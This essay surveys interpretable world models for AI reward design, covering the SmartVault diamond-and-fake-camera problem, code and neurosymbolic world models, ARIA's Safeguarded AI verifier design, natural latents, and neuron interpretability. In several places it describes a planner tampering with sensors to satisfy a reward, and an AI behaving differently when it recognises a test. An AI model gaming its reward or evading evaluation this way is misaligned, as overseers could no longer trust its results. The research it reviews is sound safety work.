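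This kind of calculation is a mechanistic estimate: it derives a network's average behaviour from the network's structure, without running it on many inputs. The obvious alternative is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the results. By 2025, ARC was aiming for mechanistic estimates at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. Researchers can check progress towards this goal by comparing both estimates with the true average, whereas nobody can measure whether a reporter's answer is what a predictor really "knows". Success would also help with estimating the risk of rare disasters. Ten thousand random trials would almost certainly never set off the alarm, whereas the calculation finds its probability at once.

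The work so far concerns small or idealised networks, which are far from a competitive world model. Better estimates also wouldn't remove a second difficulty. People could define the reward "the camera shows a diamond, for the usual reason" without understanding any of the predictor's variables. But if a planner protected the diamond by moving it to a stronger pedestal under new lights, the camera would show it for an unusual reason, as it would with a faked image. To tell that plan from a fake, somebody has to decide which departures from the usual explanation matter, and that brings back part of the translation problem.

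## Can the model be written as a program or a formal theory?

People who name the parts of a network after training may name them wrongly. Engineers can avoid that step by choosing the names first. A Python simulator of the SmartVault might have a variable for the diamond's location. The reward would then be one line of code that checks whether the variable's value is "vault", and the model wouldn't need a reporter. But somebody has to write rules that predict as well as an opaque network does, and the variables still have to get their values from sensor data.

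### Named concepts and given rules

Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit logic. In October 2026, Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, presented one for small grid worlds, which they call a Concept-Grounded World Model. The designers first list the concepts, such as "the agent is in row 1, column 2" or "there is a wall in row 1, column 3". A neural network called the encoder takes an image and gives each concept a degree of truth between 0 and 1. A predictor then computes the next state from the current state and the agent's action. The predictor has nothing to learn, because it only applies rules that the designers wrote, such as

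$$(\text{agent}_{1,2} \land \text{right} \land \lnot\,\text{wall}_{1,3}) \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,\text{agent}_{1,3}.$$

$\mathsf{X}$ means "at the next step", so this rule moves the agent one cell to the right unless a wall is in the way. Two other operators can express goals. $\mathsf{F}$ means "at some step from now on", and $\mathsf{G}$ means "at every step from now on". "The agent eventually reaches the goal" is $\mathsf{F}\,\text{at\_goal}$. The owner of the SmartVault could write $\mathsf{G}\,\text{diamond\_in\_vault}$.

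A formula also has a degree of truth, so that a computer can calculate how a small change in the plan would raise or lower it. In one version of the logic, "$a$ and $b$" has the product of the two degrees, and "not $a$" has one minus the degree of $a$. If a statement has degree $v_t$ at step $t$, this gives

$$v(\mathsf{F}) = 1 - \prod_t (1 - v_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad v(\mathsf{G}) = \prod_t v_t.$$

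An agent that is at the goal to degrees 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 over three steps therefore satisfies $\mathsf{F}\,\text{at\_goal}$ to degree 0.928. Another version uses the highest degree for $\mathsf{F}$ and the lowest for $\mathsf{G}$. The choice would matter to someone defining a reward, because if the diamond is in the vault to degree 0.99 at each of 40 steps, the first version scores the plan at 0.67 and the second at 0.99.

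The system encodes a single image and then plans using only predicted states. A plan is a table with a row for each step and a column for each action, and the entries state how strongly the agent takes each action. The system applies the rules to this table, calculates how true the goal formula is at the end, and adjusts the entries by gradient ascent to make it truer. It optimizes several starting tables at once and adds some noise to escape poor solutions. In the real game, the agent takes the action with the highest entry in each row.

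The encoder learns without anyone labelling the cells. Each training episode has only a few yes-or-no labels, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal, and the rules supply the rest. For example, if the agent pushes right and stays where it was, the cell to its right must be a wall. But the encoder can also satisfy this rule by placing the agent nowhere, so that the rule never applies. Andreoni and colleagues had to prevent this during training, because otherwise the encoder recognised the concepts poorly. It also failed at every size of training set with the second version of the logic, though the rules and labels were the same. An output named "wall" therefore doesn't necessarily track walls.

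The tests used two games. In Two Rooms, the agent has to step on a button that opens a door, then reach a goal in the other room without touching lava. In Ice Slider, the agent slides in a straight line until it hits a rock or the edge of the grid. The neural baseline, LeWorldModel, learns both its encoder and its predictor. It received a reward signal at every frame and could observe the game again every five actions, while the Concept-Grounded World Model planned once from the first image.

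| Task | Concept-Grounded World Model | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Two Rooms, with changed door dynamics | 94.9% solved | 7.2% solved |
| Ice Slider, up to 20 actions | 100% | 69.1% |
| Ice Slider, no more actions than the shortest solution | 100% | 3.6% |

In the first task, the door opens and closes at every step once the agent has pressed the button, and it crushes an agent standing in it. Neither system had trained on such a door, but the researchers wrote new rules for the Concept-Grounded World Model, while LeWorldModel had only what it had learned about the old door. The comparison shows how useful correct rules are and how easily people can replace them. It doesn't test whether a readable model can learn how a world works, because the researchers supplied complete rules for every game.

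At the start of a plan, the neural baseline was about as readable as the other system. A linear probe trained on the true states recovered the concepts nearly perfectly from the baseline's internal state for images it had just received. The baseline fell behind when it had to predict many steps ahead, because its weakness was in the dynamics, which the other system didn't have to learn.

Andreoni and colleagues acknowledge this limit and two others: their worlds are deterministic, and a single image shows every concept. The last assumption excludes the SmartVault's main problem. If a thief takes the diamond and covers the camera lens with a perfect photograph of it in the vault, the encoder will still give "diamond in vault" a degree close to 1, and the inferences drawn from that value will be valid but rest on a false premise. Although the goal formula refers to the diamond, its value at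 the first step is computed from the camera image.

### Models that a language model writes

Complete rules exist for few environments outside games, but a language model can try to write them. An early system of this kind was WorldCoder, presented by Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis in 2024. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), its language model writes Python functions for the state, actions, transitions and reward. Only the Python runs during planning, which takes little compute. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) searched over candidate programs and used feedback from failed ones to repair the code. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, points out that people can inspect such a program, replay its predictions exactly, and test it separately from the language model that wrote it.

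One program that covers a whole world is hard to find. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, use hundreds of small ones instead. One might state that the player dies on touching a skull, and another that pressing left on a platform gives the player a horizontal velocity of −2. Each small program, or expert, turns into a probability distribution that peaks at the value it predicts and is flat for anything it doesn't mention. If $h$ is the history of observations and actions, the combined prediction for the next observation $o$ is

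$$P(o \mid h) \propto \prod_i p_i(o \mid h)^{\theta_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the distribution from expert $i$ and $\theta_i$ is its weight.

Suppose the velocity can be −2, 0 or 2, and each expert gives its preferred value a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. The expert for pressing left has weight 1 and predicts −2. A wall blocks the way, and the expert for walls has weight 2 and predicts 0. Raising each expert's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplying the results and rescaling gives velocity 0 a probability of about 0.88 and velocity −2 about 0.11, so the wall mostly overrides the button even though no rule mentions both.

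The language model writes the experts from short stretches of recorded play. A standard optimiser then fits the experts' weights to the recording, the system deletes experts with very low weights, and the cycle repeats as new observations arrive. Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested this on two Atari games, with less than a minute of demonstration for each. In Pong, the score is the player's points minus the opponent's. In Montezuma's Revenge, the score is positive only if the player collects a key. They compared the method with PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning with no world model.

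| Method | Pong | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with a planner | −17.0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with a planner | −12.3 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 0 |

The small programs do better when data is scarce. In Pong, where practice is easy to get and rewards are frequent, the opaque method eventually does far better. In Montezuma's Revenge, the opaque method never finds the key, while PoE-World's planner finds it by simulating play in its world model, even though the demonstration never showed anyone collecting it.

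These scores are for acting, and the models' predictions were often wrong. On 1,000 random frames of Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World predicted the whole next observation correctly 31 percent of the time and WorldCoder 10 percent. For individual properties of moving objects, they were correct 76 and 58 percent of the time. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also added hard constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes, which raised the planner's successes from two to five in nine attempts but accuracy only from 30 to 31 percent. Nine attempts are few, but the result suggests that a model's average accuracy may be a poor measure of how well a planner can use it.

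A person can read any one of PoE-World's rules, but the model for Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines, and each prediction depends on the weights of all the experts that apply to it. WorldCoder's model has fewer than 100 lines and is much easier to read, but it predicts that the player can fly around the map. Both also need a separate program to turn Atari's images into lists of objects, and researchers had to adapt that program by hand for each game.

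### Learning the rules of an unexplained game

By 2026, language models could write the object detector too. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, first released July 2026) tackles ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games. The player sees only pixels and rewards, and is not told what the objects are, what the actions do or what the goal is. Later levels introduce new mechanics.

OPINE-World keeps separate programs for extracting objects from the pixels, predicting transitions and predicting rewards. After every action, the system compares its prediction with what happened. Any mismatch becomes a counterexample, and a language model rewrites the code until it reproduces the recorded history. A planner then uses the programs to search for actions that lead to a predicted reward. A failed plan becomes another counterexample.

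In one game, clicking a cell changes its colour, and the player has to give each cell $c$ the target colour $\gamma(c)$ that a neighbouring square specifies. The goal fits on one line:

$$R(s, a, s') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s'(c) = \gamma(c) \text{ for every cell } c,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the state after the action. OPINE-World infers this goal from the rewards it receives, but a person who understood the variables could delete the line and write a different one.

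The system also keeps notes in ordinary language about hypotheses too vague to code, and tallies of what each action has done to each type of object. The tallies help it notice when its vocabulary is too coarse. In a deterministic game, the same action on the same type of object in the same circumstances must always have the same effect. If clicking a blue tile sometimes opens a door and sometimes doesn't, the model is missing a distinction. Each combination gets a priority for further tests of

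$$1 - \frac{\text{count of its most common outcome}}{1 + \text{number of observations}}.$$

A combination that has given the same result nine times out of nine scores 0.1. One that has split five to four scores 0.5, and so does one that the system has tried only once. This is a mechanical test for a kind of ontology error, and few other methods have one. It only catches errors that show up in the observations, so a perfect fake would not trigger it.

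OPINE-World scored far higher than the bare language models on the main measure, Relative Human Action Efficiency, which compares the system's use of actions with that of people. GPT-5.5 scored 0.5 percent alone and 84.3 percent with OPINE-World, completing 21 of the 25 public games. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 1.5 to 78.4 percent and completed 20. When Courtis and colleagues removed the tallies, Opus's score fell to 58.2 percent and it completed 12 games. In nine games they examined where the removal made a difference, the reduced system's programs captured 96.4 percent of the effects it had observed, close to the full system's 99.9 percent, but it had observed only 449 distinct effects, compared with 920.

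A program can reproduce its entire history and still be wrong about an object that nobody has touched, as Courtis and colleagues acknowledge. This kind of failure is worrying for a reward defined on the program, and reading the code wouldn't reveal a missing mechanic unless the reader already knew about it.

They also varied how the language model organised its code, using one demanding game and giving every version the same evidence. Programs with separate rules for each type of object predicted new transitions worst. Many effects involved several objects at once, and the more accurate programs worked out those interactions jointly. The neatest layout for a human reader may therefore not predict best, even in a small game.

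### From games to open worlds

Each ARC-AGI-3 game is itself a program, so a correct program of moderate length certainly exists, and the learner only has to find it or an equivalent. No such program may exist for a city or a hospital. Piriyakulkij and colleagues write that Atari "(and the real world)" is too complex for any learnable program to simulate perfectly, so they settled for approximate probabilities. Language models have become much better programmers since May 2025, and results like OPINE-World's suggest that learned programs can now model much more complex games. But better programming helps only with regularities that can be written as manageable code. Courtis and colleagues tested only deterministic worlds with discrete states, and expect random or continuous ones to need significant extensions.

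Their comparison also leaves out purely opaque methods and systems with much stronger language models. Their results show that writing a program adds a great deal to a given language model, but not that the program is competitive.

A model can cover more of the world if code handles the events and a neural network handles their appearance. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent maintains a program that governs what happens in a visual world, and a learned video model turns the program's state into realistic images. A designer could define a reward on the program's variables instead of the pixels, which works because the program determines what the images show. In a model of a real vault, the variables would have to track events that the program doesn't control, using sensors that somebody may have tampered with.

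### Guaranteed safe AI

A readable model might be worth having even if it can't predict everything a rival's model can. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose using one to check an AI's actions. Their design has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
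- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on a probability, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

The AI that proposes the actions can remain opaque, because the proof is about what those actions would do. Dalrymple and colleagues think this approach could give strong guarantees and still be competitive with systems that have none.

Their case rests on the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day. In an older example, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade. Testing also relies on conditions after release being similar to those during the test, and an AI that can recognise a test may deliberately behave differently during it.

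The design allows for an uncertain world model. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of models that might be right, $\pi$ the AI's policy, and $\varepsilon$ the highest acceptable probability of harm. A guarantee could then take the form

$$\max_{M \in \mathcal{M}} P_M(\text{harm} \mid \pi) \le \varepsilon.$$

Suppose three models of the SmartVault put the probability that a plan loses the diamond at 0.001, 0.002 and 0.02, and the limit is 0.01. If the owner considers the models equally likely, the average is about 0.008 and the plan passes. If the owner has no basis for weighting the models, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, the owner uses the worst case, 0.02, and the plan fails. The paper calls for world models that can express both kinds of uncertainty.

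The specification serves as the reward function, but it is a test to pass instead of a quantity to maximise. Writing one for "harm" in general would require formal definitions of harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues cite theoretical proposals for both, and suggest using several specifications, or a distribution over them, when no single one is adequate. The world model can ignore future effects that are irrelevant to the specification, but it must cover all the relevant ones and should err on the side of including too many.

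### What became of the Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build this design was Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple directed. Under its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. The demonstrations were meant to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

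In November 2025, shortly before applications were due to close, the programme cancelled a phase that would have funded a dedicated team to develop AI systems that could use its tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so many of the necessary skills would probably arrive without the programme's help. Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win, and the decision to cancel came when ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop.

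Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out the new plan in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million meant for fine-tuning machine learning models went to tooling instead, and that ARIA cancelled the machine learning area. Ammann's second reason for the change is that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now focuses on helping society withstand the effects of AI, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

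World models remain part of the plan. The toolkit is meant to let many AI agents write formal models and proofs together in a common language that can combine differential equations, random processes, computer programs and neural networks. A specification might limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people will need good tools for checking them.

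The programme made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the state of politics, not because it had tried to build a broad world model and failed, so the change isn't evidence that such a model is impossible. But the choice to start with software is significant, because software is the easiest case for a formal model. The code already states most of what the program will do. An earlier American programme, HACMS, had shown that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew. The work needed to prove software correct grew steeply with the size of the system, and Ammann hopes that AI will change that. For subjects such as climate or epidemics, where causes are uncertain, the thesis suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

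### Does the design assume the hard part?

In the forum discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, one commenter was enthusiastic about searching for any readable hypothesis that predicts well, but thought that building a readable world model as capable as the AI was very likely "totally unworkable even with vast amounts of AI labor". The commenter also argued that making the verifier conservative wouldn't help much. Suppose an AI writes software, and the verifier has to separate safe code from code that contains an unknown security flaw. If the world model can't distinguish the two, a cautious verifier will block all code. If it can, it probably needs nearly as much intelligence as the AI that wrote the code. A model that detailed would also take a lot of compute to run even once, and proving things about its behaviour on many inputs would be harder still.

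The commenter then argued that people would be safe if they had two things: access to all the relevant latent variables in a model that predicts them as well as the AI does, and a definition of harm in terms of those variables. The first is "just the ELK problem", the difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge that Christiano and colleagues described. The second may hardly be necessary, since people could usually look at the variables and judge for themselves. On this view, the specification and the proof are the easy parts, and the design assumes that the hard part, getting access to the variables, is already solved.

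Skalse, one of the paper's two lead authors, answered that this depends on where the model comes from. Anyone who trains an opaque network to predict sensor data and then tries to extract the latent variables has to solve ELK, and Skalse wasn't optimistic about that. But people could write the model themselves with help from language models, or train a network to directly predict the variables in the definition of harm. That network would be opaque, but its outputs would have known meanings.

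Training it requires examples in which people know the true values. Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the paper, describes the same obstacle in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, where he says that a model that has had no examples of a variable may be unable to answer questions about it. Like the training data for a reporter, these examples can't include fakes that nobody has detected. When the commenter asked about generalisation, Skalse said the idea was to have access to the latent variables during training and to prove things only about situations within the range of the training data. That restriction is reasonable for a narrow machine, but a planner that searches for plans nobody has tried will keep leaving that range.

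Skalse's other, stronger reply is that the model only has to predict what the specification mentions, which is sometimes much easier than predicting everything. Engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate, and cryptographers can prove that a protocol is secure without modelling its users. In chess, learning the rules is far easier than learning to play well. Someone could train a network on the rules, estimate how often it errs, and then prove that a chess program can't lose within a certain number of moves if the network is right. The program might still exploit the network's errors, but the operators could compare each prediction with what happens on the board and switch to a safe mode at the first mismatch.

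The commenter doubted that this would help much, because almost anything can affect a safety-relevant variable through some chain of events. Predicting only those variables would then be like predicting only the lower-case version of scientific papers, which is no easier than predicting the papers. The commenter also asked for cases that a less capable world model could verify but ordinary engineering tools can't. Skalse's best candidate is a detailed computational model of the human body. People might be able to use it to prove whether a new chemical is safe to swallow, even if it leaves out a great deal of the knowledge in the AI that designed the chemical.

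The disagreement is partly about which tasks people have in mind. "The AI will never send a message outside this channel" is a property of a computer system that people designed, and a modest model may be enough to prove it. "The diamond is safe" depends on thieves, guards and any way a planner might find to tamper with a camera. For rewards of that kind, the commenter is right that once people have a model that predicts the relevant variables competitively, and know which variables those are, they have solved most of Christiano's problem.

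Skalse concedes that some tasks may have no interpretable program that solves them, or none that anyone can find even with the help of powerful AI, so competitive systems will probably need some opaque components. But Skalse still sees a real possibility that anything can be made interpretable, and argues that if people can explain their reasoning about a problem, it probably has a mostly readable solution.

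## Do strong predictors use human concepts anyway?

Skalse's optimism about readable models would be easier to accept if strong predictors used human concepts without being designed to. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that they mostly do. On this view, any good predictor will benefit from tracking certain parts of the world, and the best summary of each part depends more on the world than on the predictor. For example, hardly any details about a tree's cells affect what happens ten metres away, but its height, species and position do. A person and a machine that both need to predict the surroundings should therefore end up with variables for those properties. If the hypothesis is right, serious ontology mismatches are rare, and a competitive model already contains most of what people need to define a reward.

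### Reading the goal off the model

The forum essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* bases a research plan on this hypothesis. It argues that tools for reading and editing an AI's world model would be enough, even if the AI's plans and goals stayed opaque. People could retrain the AI to aim at a concept they had found in the model, or they could keep only the model and train a new planner on it, with a reward defined on the model's concepts. According to the essay, one advantage of training a new planner is that it would not inherit any goals the old AI had formed.

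The essay's other reason for optimism is that the world model's entries should follow a consistent format, because a planner and many learned habits all have to look things up in it. People who worked out the format could then read the whole model at once instead of deciphering it one concept at a time. This requires a single model rather than scattered pieces. According to the essay, general tasks should produce one. For example, an AI that plays chess against someone while arguing with them does better if it combines the two, since a heated argument may distract the opponent from the game.

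The essay concedes that the evidence from language models was mixed. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it described the Tower as if it stood there, but it didn't mention the Tower when the conversation was about Rome. The essay suggests that researchers had not yet found the unified model, or that one appears only in more capable systems. Either explanation may be true, but both make the prediction hard to refute by studying any particular network.

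Several commenters accepted part of the argument. One was very optimistic about finding variables for objects such as chairs, but very pessimistic about getting "human values" without extra work, or even "humans" if the concept has to cover uploaded minds. The essayist agreed that human values might be too muddled and hoped for more concrete targets, such as doing what the person giving an instruction meant. Another commenter thought values would be easy to find, because even tiny language networks have clear signals for whether a text expresses happiness or displeasure. But those signals track what people express, which can differ from what they feel, as when a frightened actor expresses happiness.

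In a further reply, a commenter distinguishes three conditions that the hypothesis tends to treat as one. The world has to contain a natural abstraction, the AI has to devote enough capacity to it to learn it faithfully, and people have to be able to understand it. The commenter thought all three were reasonably likely to hold for trees and dogs. A reward for protecting people also needs concepts such as consent and deception, and each condition is less certain for those.

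### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of the hypothesis into a theorem. They consider two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with completely different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her variable $\Lambda$ is a function of Bob's variables, whatever those are. The answer is that $\Lambda$ must be a natural latent, which means that it satisfies two conditions:

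- Mediation: once we know $\Lambda$, neither observable gives any further information about the other, so $P(x_1, x_2 \mid \lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \lambda)\,P(x_2 \mid \lambda)$.
- Redundancy: either observable is enough to work out $\Lambda$, so $H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$, where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

Temperature is the standard example. If a gas in a closed container has reached equilibrium, we can estimate its temperature very precisely from either of two well-separated chunks. Once we know the temperature, the motion of the molecules in one chunk gives us almost no further information about the molecules in the other.

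The proof assumes that Bob's variables also satisfy mediation, so everything $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common must pass through them. Alice's $\Lambda$ appears in both observables, so Bob's variables must determine it. The converse holds because Bob can use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent variable. A guarantee that covers every possible Bob must cover both choices, so Alice must be able to recover $\Lambda$ from either observable alone.

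The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, takes the median of the results, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The medians almost always match unless the coin is nearly fair. After seeing one batch, the uncertainty about the other's median averages 0.058 bits, so the theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

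Natural latents don't always exist, as Wentworth and Lorell point out. If two witnesses to a theft are each right 80 percent of the time, neither account is enough to establish what happened, so redundancy fails. Even when a natural latent exists, the theorem guarantees only that some function connects Bob's variables to it. That function could take a lot of computation, and nobody may know how to find it. If Bob's "latent variable" is the raw camera picture, the theorem is satisfied, but people learn nothing they couldn't already see.

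The theorem also measures errors on average, which matters for rewards. Suppose two cameras watch the SmartVault, and treat each picture as simply showing a diamond or not. The diamond is in the vault on half of all days. On one day in 10,000, it is gone and a perfect fake fools both cameras. We can then compare two variables:

| Variable | Error in mediation | Error in redundancy |
|---|---|---|
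| "The diamond is in the vault" | 0.0014 bits | 0.0014 bits |
| "The cameras show a diamond" | 0 | 0 |

Both are far closer to natural latents than Carol's median, but the one that satisfies the conditions exactly, "the cameras show a diamond", is the wrong one for a reward. A supporter of the hypothesis could reply that real diamonds have many other effects, so a broader set of observations would pick out the right variable. This is partly true, because if we replace one camera with a jeweller who always recognises a real diamond, "the cameras show a diamond" loses its advantage. The jeweller's report doesn't determine whether the cameras show a diamond. But both variables then have the same redundancy error, 0.0014 bits, and no mediation error, so the conditions still don't favour the diamond itself.

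### Do different networks learn the same concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that concepts converge in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have identified most of the things a word could refer to. Neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise, and engineers can sometimes merge parts of different networks into one that works. They also cite Huh and colleagues' 2024 platonic representation hypothesis that different modern networks largely converge on the same internal representations.

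One way to test for convergence is to show two networks the same 1,000 pictures and list, for each picture, the ten others that each network represents most similarly. If the two lists share six pictures on average, when chance would give about 0.1, the networks clearly organise the pictures in similar ways. But this only shows that the networks agree with each other on ordinary inputs. Both may represent a diamond and a good photograph of one almost identically, and a shared failure to distinguish them would raise the score.

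Common origins may also explain some of the similarity. Networks often train on much of the same data, and the article on merging that Wentworth and Lorell cite is about fine-tuned language models, which often start from the same network. Convergence between networks trained on different kinds of data would be better evidence that the shared structure comes from the world.

### Predicting planets without Newton

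Planetary motion is a cleaner test because people already know the right concepts. Kepler described each planet's path as an ellipse, which predicts its future positions well. Newton explained the ellipses with forces, and the same laws apply to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits also learned something like Newton's concepts.

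Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 is perfect). They then trained it further on small sets of examples from related tasks and looked at its answers for the remaining cases. A network that already represents masses, distances and velocities should use those quantities to generalise. This one often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

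In the most direct test, Vafa and colleagues trained the network to output the force on each planet, then searched for a formula that matched its outputs. Newton's law is $F \propto m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, none of them close to Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of the five didn't include distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law every time from a comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

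Networks trained on the board game Othello had a related weakness. Vafa and colleagues trained them further to reconstruct the board from the sequence of moves. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The original training had rewarded only predictions of the next move, so it did little to make the networks distinguish boards that allow the same moves. Training a model to predict camera footage likewise does little to make it distinguish a diamond from a perfect fake, unless the difference affects something the camera shows later.

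*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit became four fuzzy clumps in its internal map of space, which makes distances, and therefore forces, hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. They also added noise to past positions during training so that the network learned to correct small errors before they built up.

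With these changes, the network learned recognisable concepts, but which ones depended on how much of the past it could use. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for two sets of variables, and measured how well the probes recovered each:

| Past positions available | Ellipse variables ($R^2$) | Force variables ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

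Together, the two studies are fairly good news for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Once the geometry was clear from the input, a general-purpose network found variables that astronomers had taken centuries to develop. But there were two natural sets of variables, and the network given the longer history relied on ellipses and predicted more accurately.

The difference would matter if a planner could push an asteroid with a rocket and its reward depended on where the asteroid's orbit would take it. Ten steps after the push, an ellipse fitted to the last 100 positions would still mostly describe the old orbit, whereas the gravitational force depends only on where the asteroid is now. Liu and colleagues speculate that models based on mechanisms are the ones that will generalise to radically new situations, though they didn't test this. They also knew which variables to look for, unlike people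 examining a model of an unfamiliar system.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, give an older example of accurate predictions from bad latent variables. Ptolemy's model predicted positions in the sky well but implied that the Moon's distance from the Earth varied by a factor of two. A reward based on that distance would not have worked, although one based on the Moon's position in the sky would have.

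Teoh and colleagues show that ordinary training to predict the next token doesn't guarantee a compact state of the world, because a transformer can keep looking back at its whole input. Their remedy is to also train the network to predict its own next internal state from its current state and the next token. In the ideal case, each internal state $b$ then becomes a belief state, meaning that someone who knew only $b$ could predict the rest of the sequence as well as someone who had read the whole input:

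$$P(\text{later tokens} \mid b) = P(\text{later tokens} \mid \text{all tokens so far}).$$

In their tests, this improved planning and reasoning compared with ordinary training, so a tidier state needn't make a network less capable. A tidier state would also give people fewer places to look for a variable. But the equation would still hold if we scrambled the contents of $b$ with any reversible code, so satisfying it doesn't make the state readable.

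### Are neurons already readable?

The most favourable recent evidence comes from individual neurons. Many researchers had given up on reading neurons directly because a single neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neuron. If so, people need a second model to separate the concepts before they can study the network.

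In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the original examples. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of that early image network were readable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the network's size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100 percent of them were easy to interpret.

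For the open language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimates that about 90 percent of these sides have one main job. Roughly another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Many neurons that appear to mix jobs gradually came to respond to more things during training. One neuron at first responded only to the letters "iy", later also to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

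Other teams have reached compatible results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that describing a language model's computation takes about as few neurons as learned features, which researchers had adopted to replace neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output, not only what activates it. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to the fact.

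Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons, then tested whether the descriptions were accurate enough to make predictions. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The descriptions also helped a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something real, because they still worked beyond the observed examples.

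However, random text is an easy comparison, and a reward also has to be right about text that almost fits a concept. One neuron Shone and Dunlap describe adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The label "John" is correct, but a reward would need to distinguish the two. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the neurons Shone and Dunlap selected to detect harmful text usually did better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

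A whole computation can also be hard to follow even when each neuron is readable. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. That leaves 320 neurons per layer for each token, or 12,800 for a model with 40 layers of that size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same error limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. More capable models in a family may therefore take more work to follow, even if each neuron is clear.

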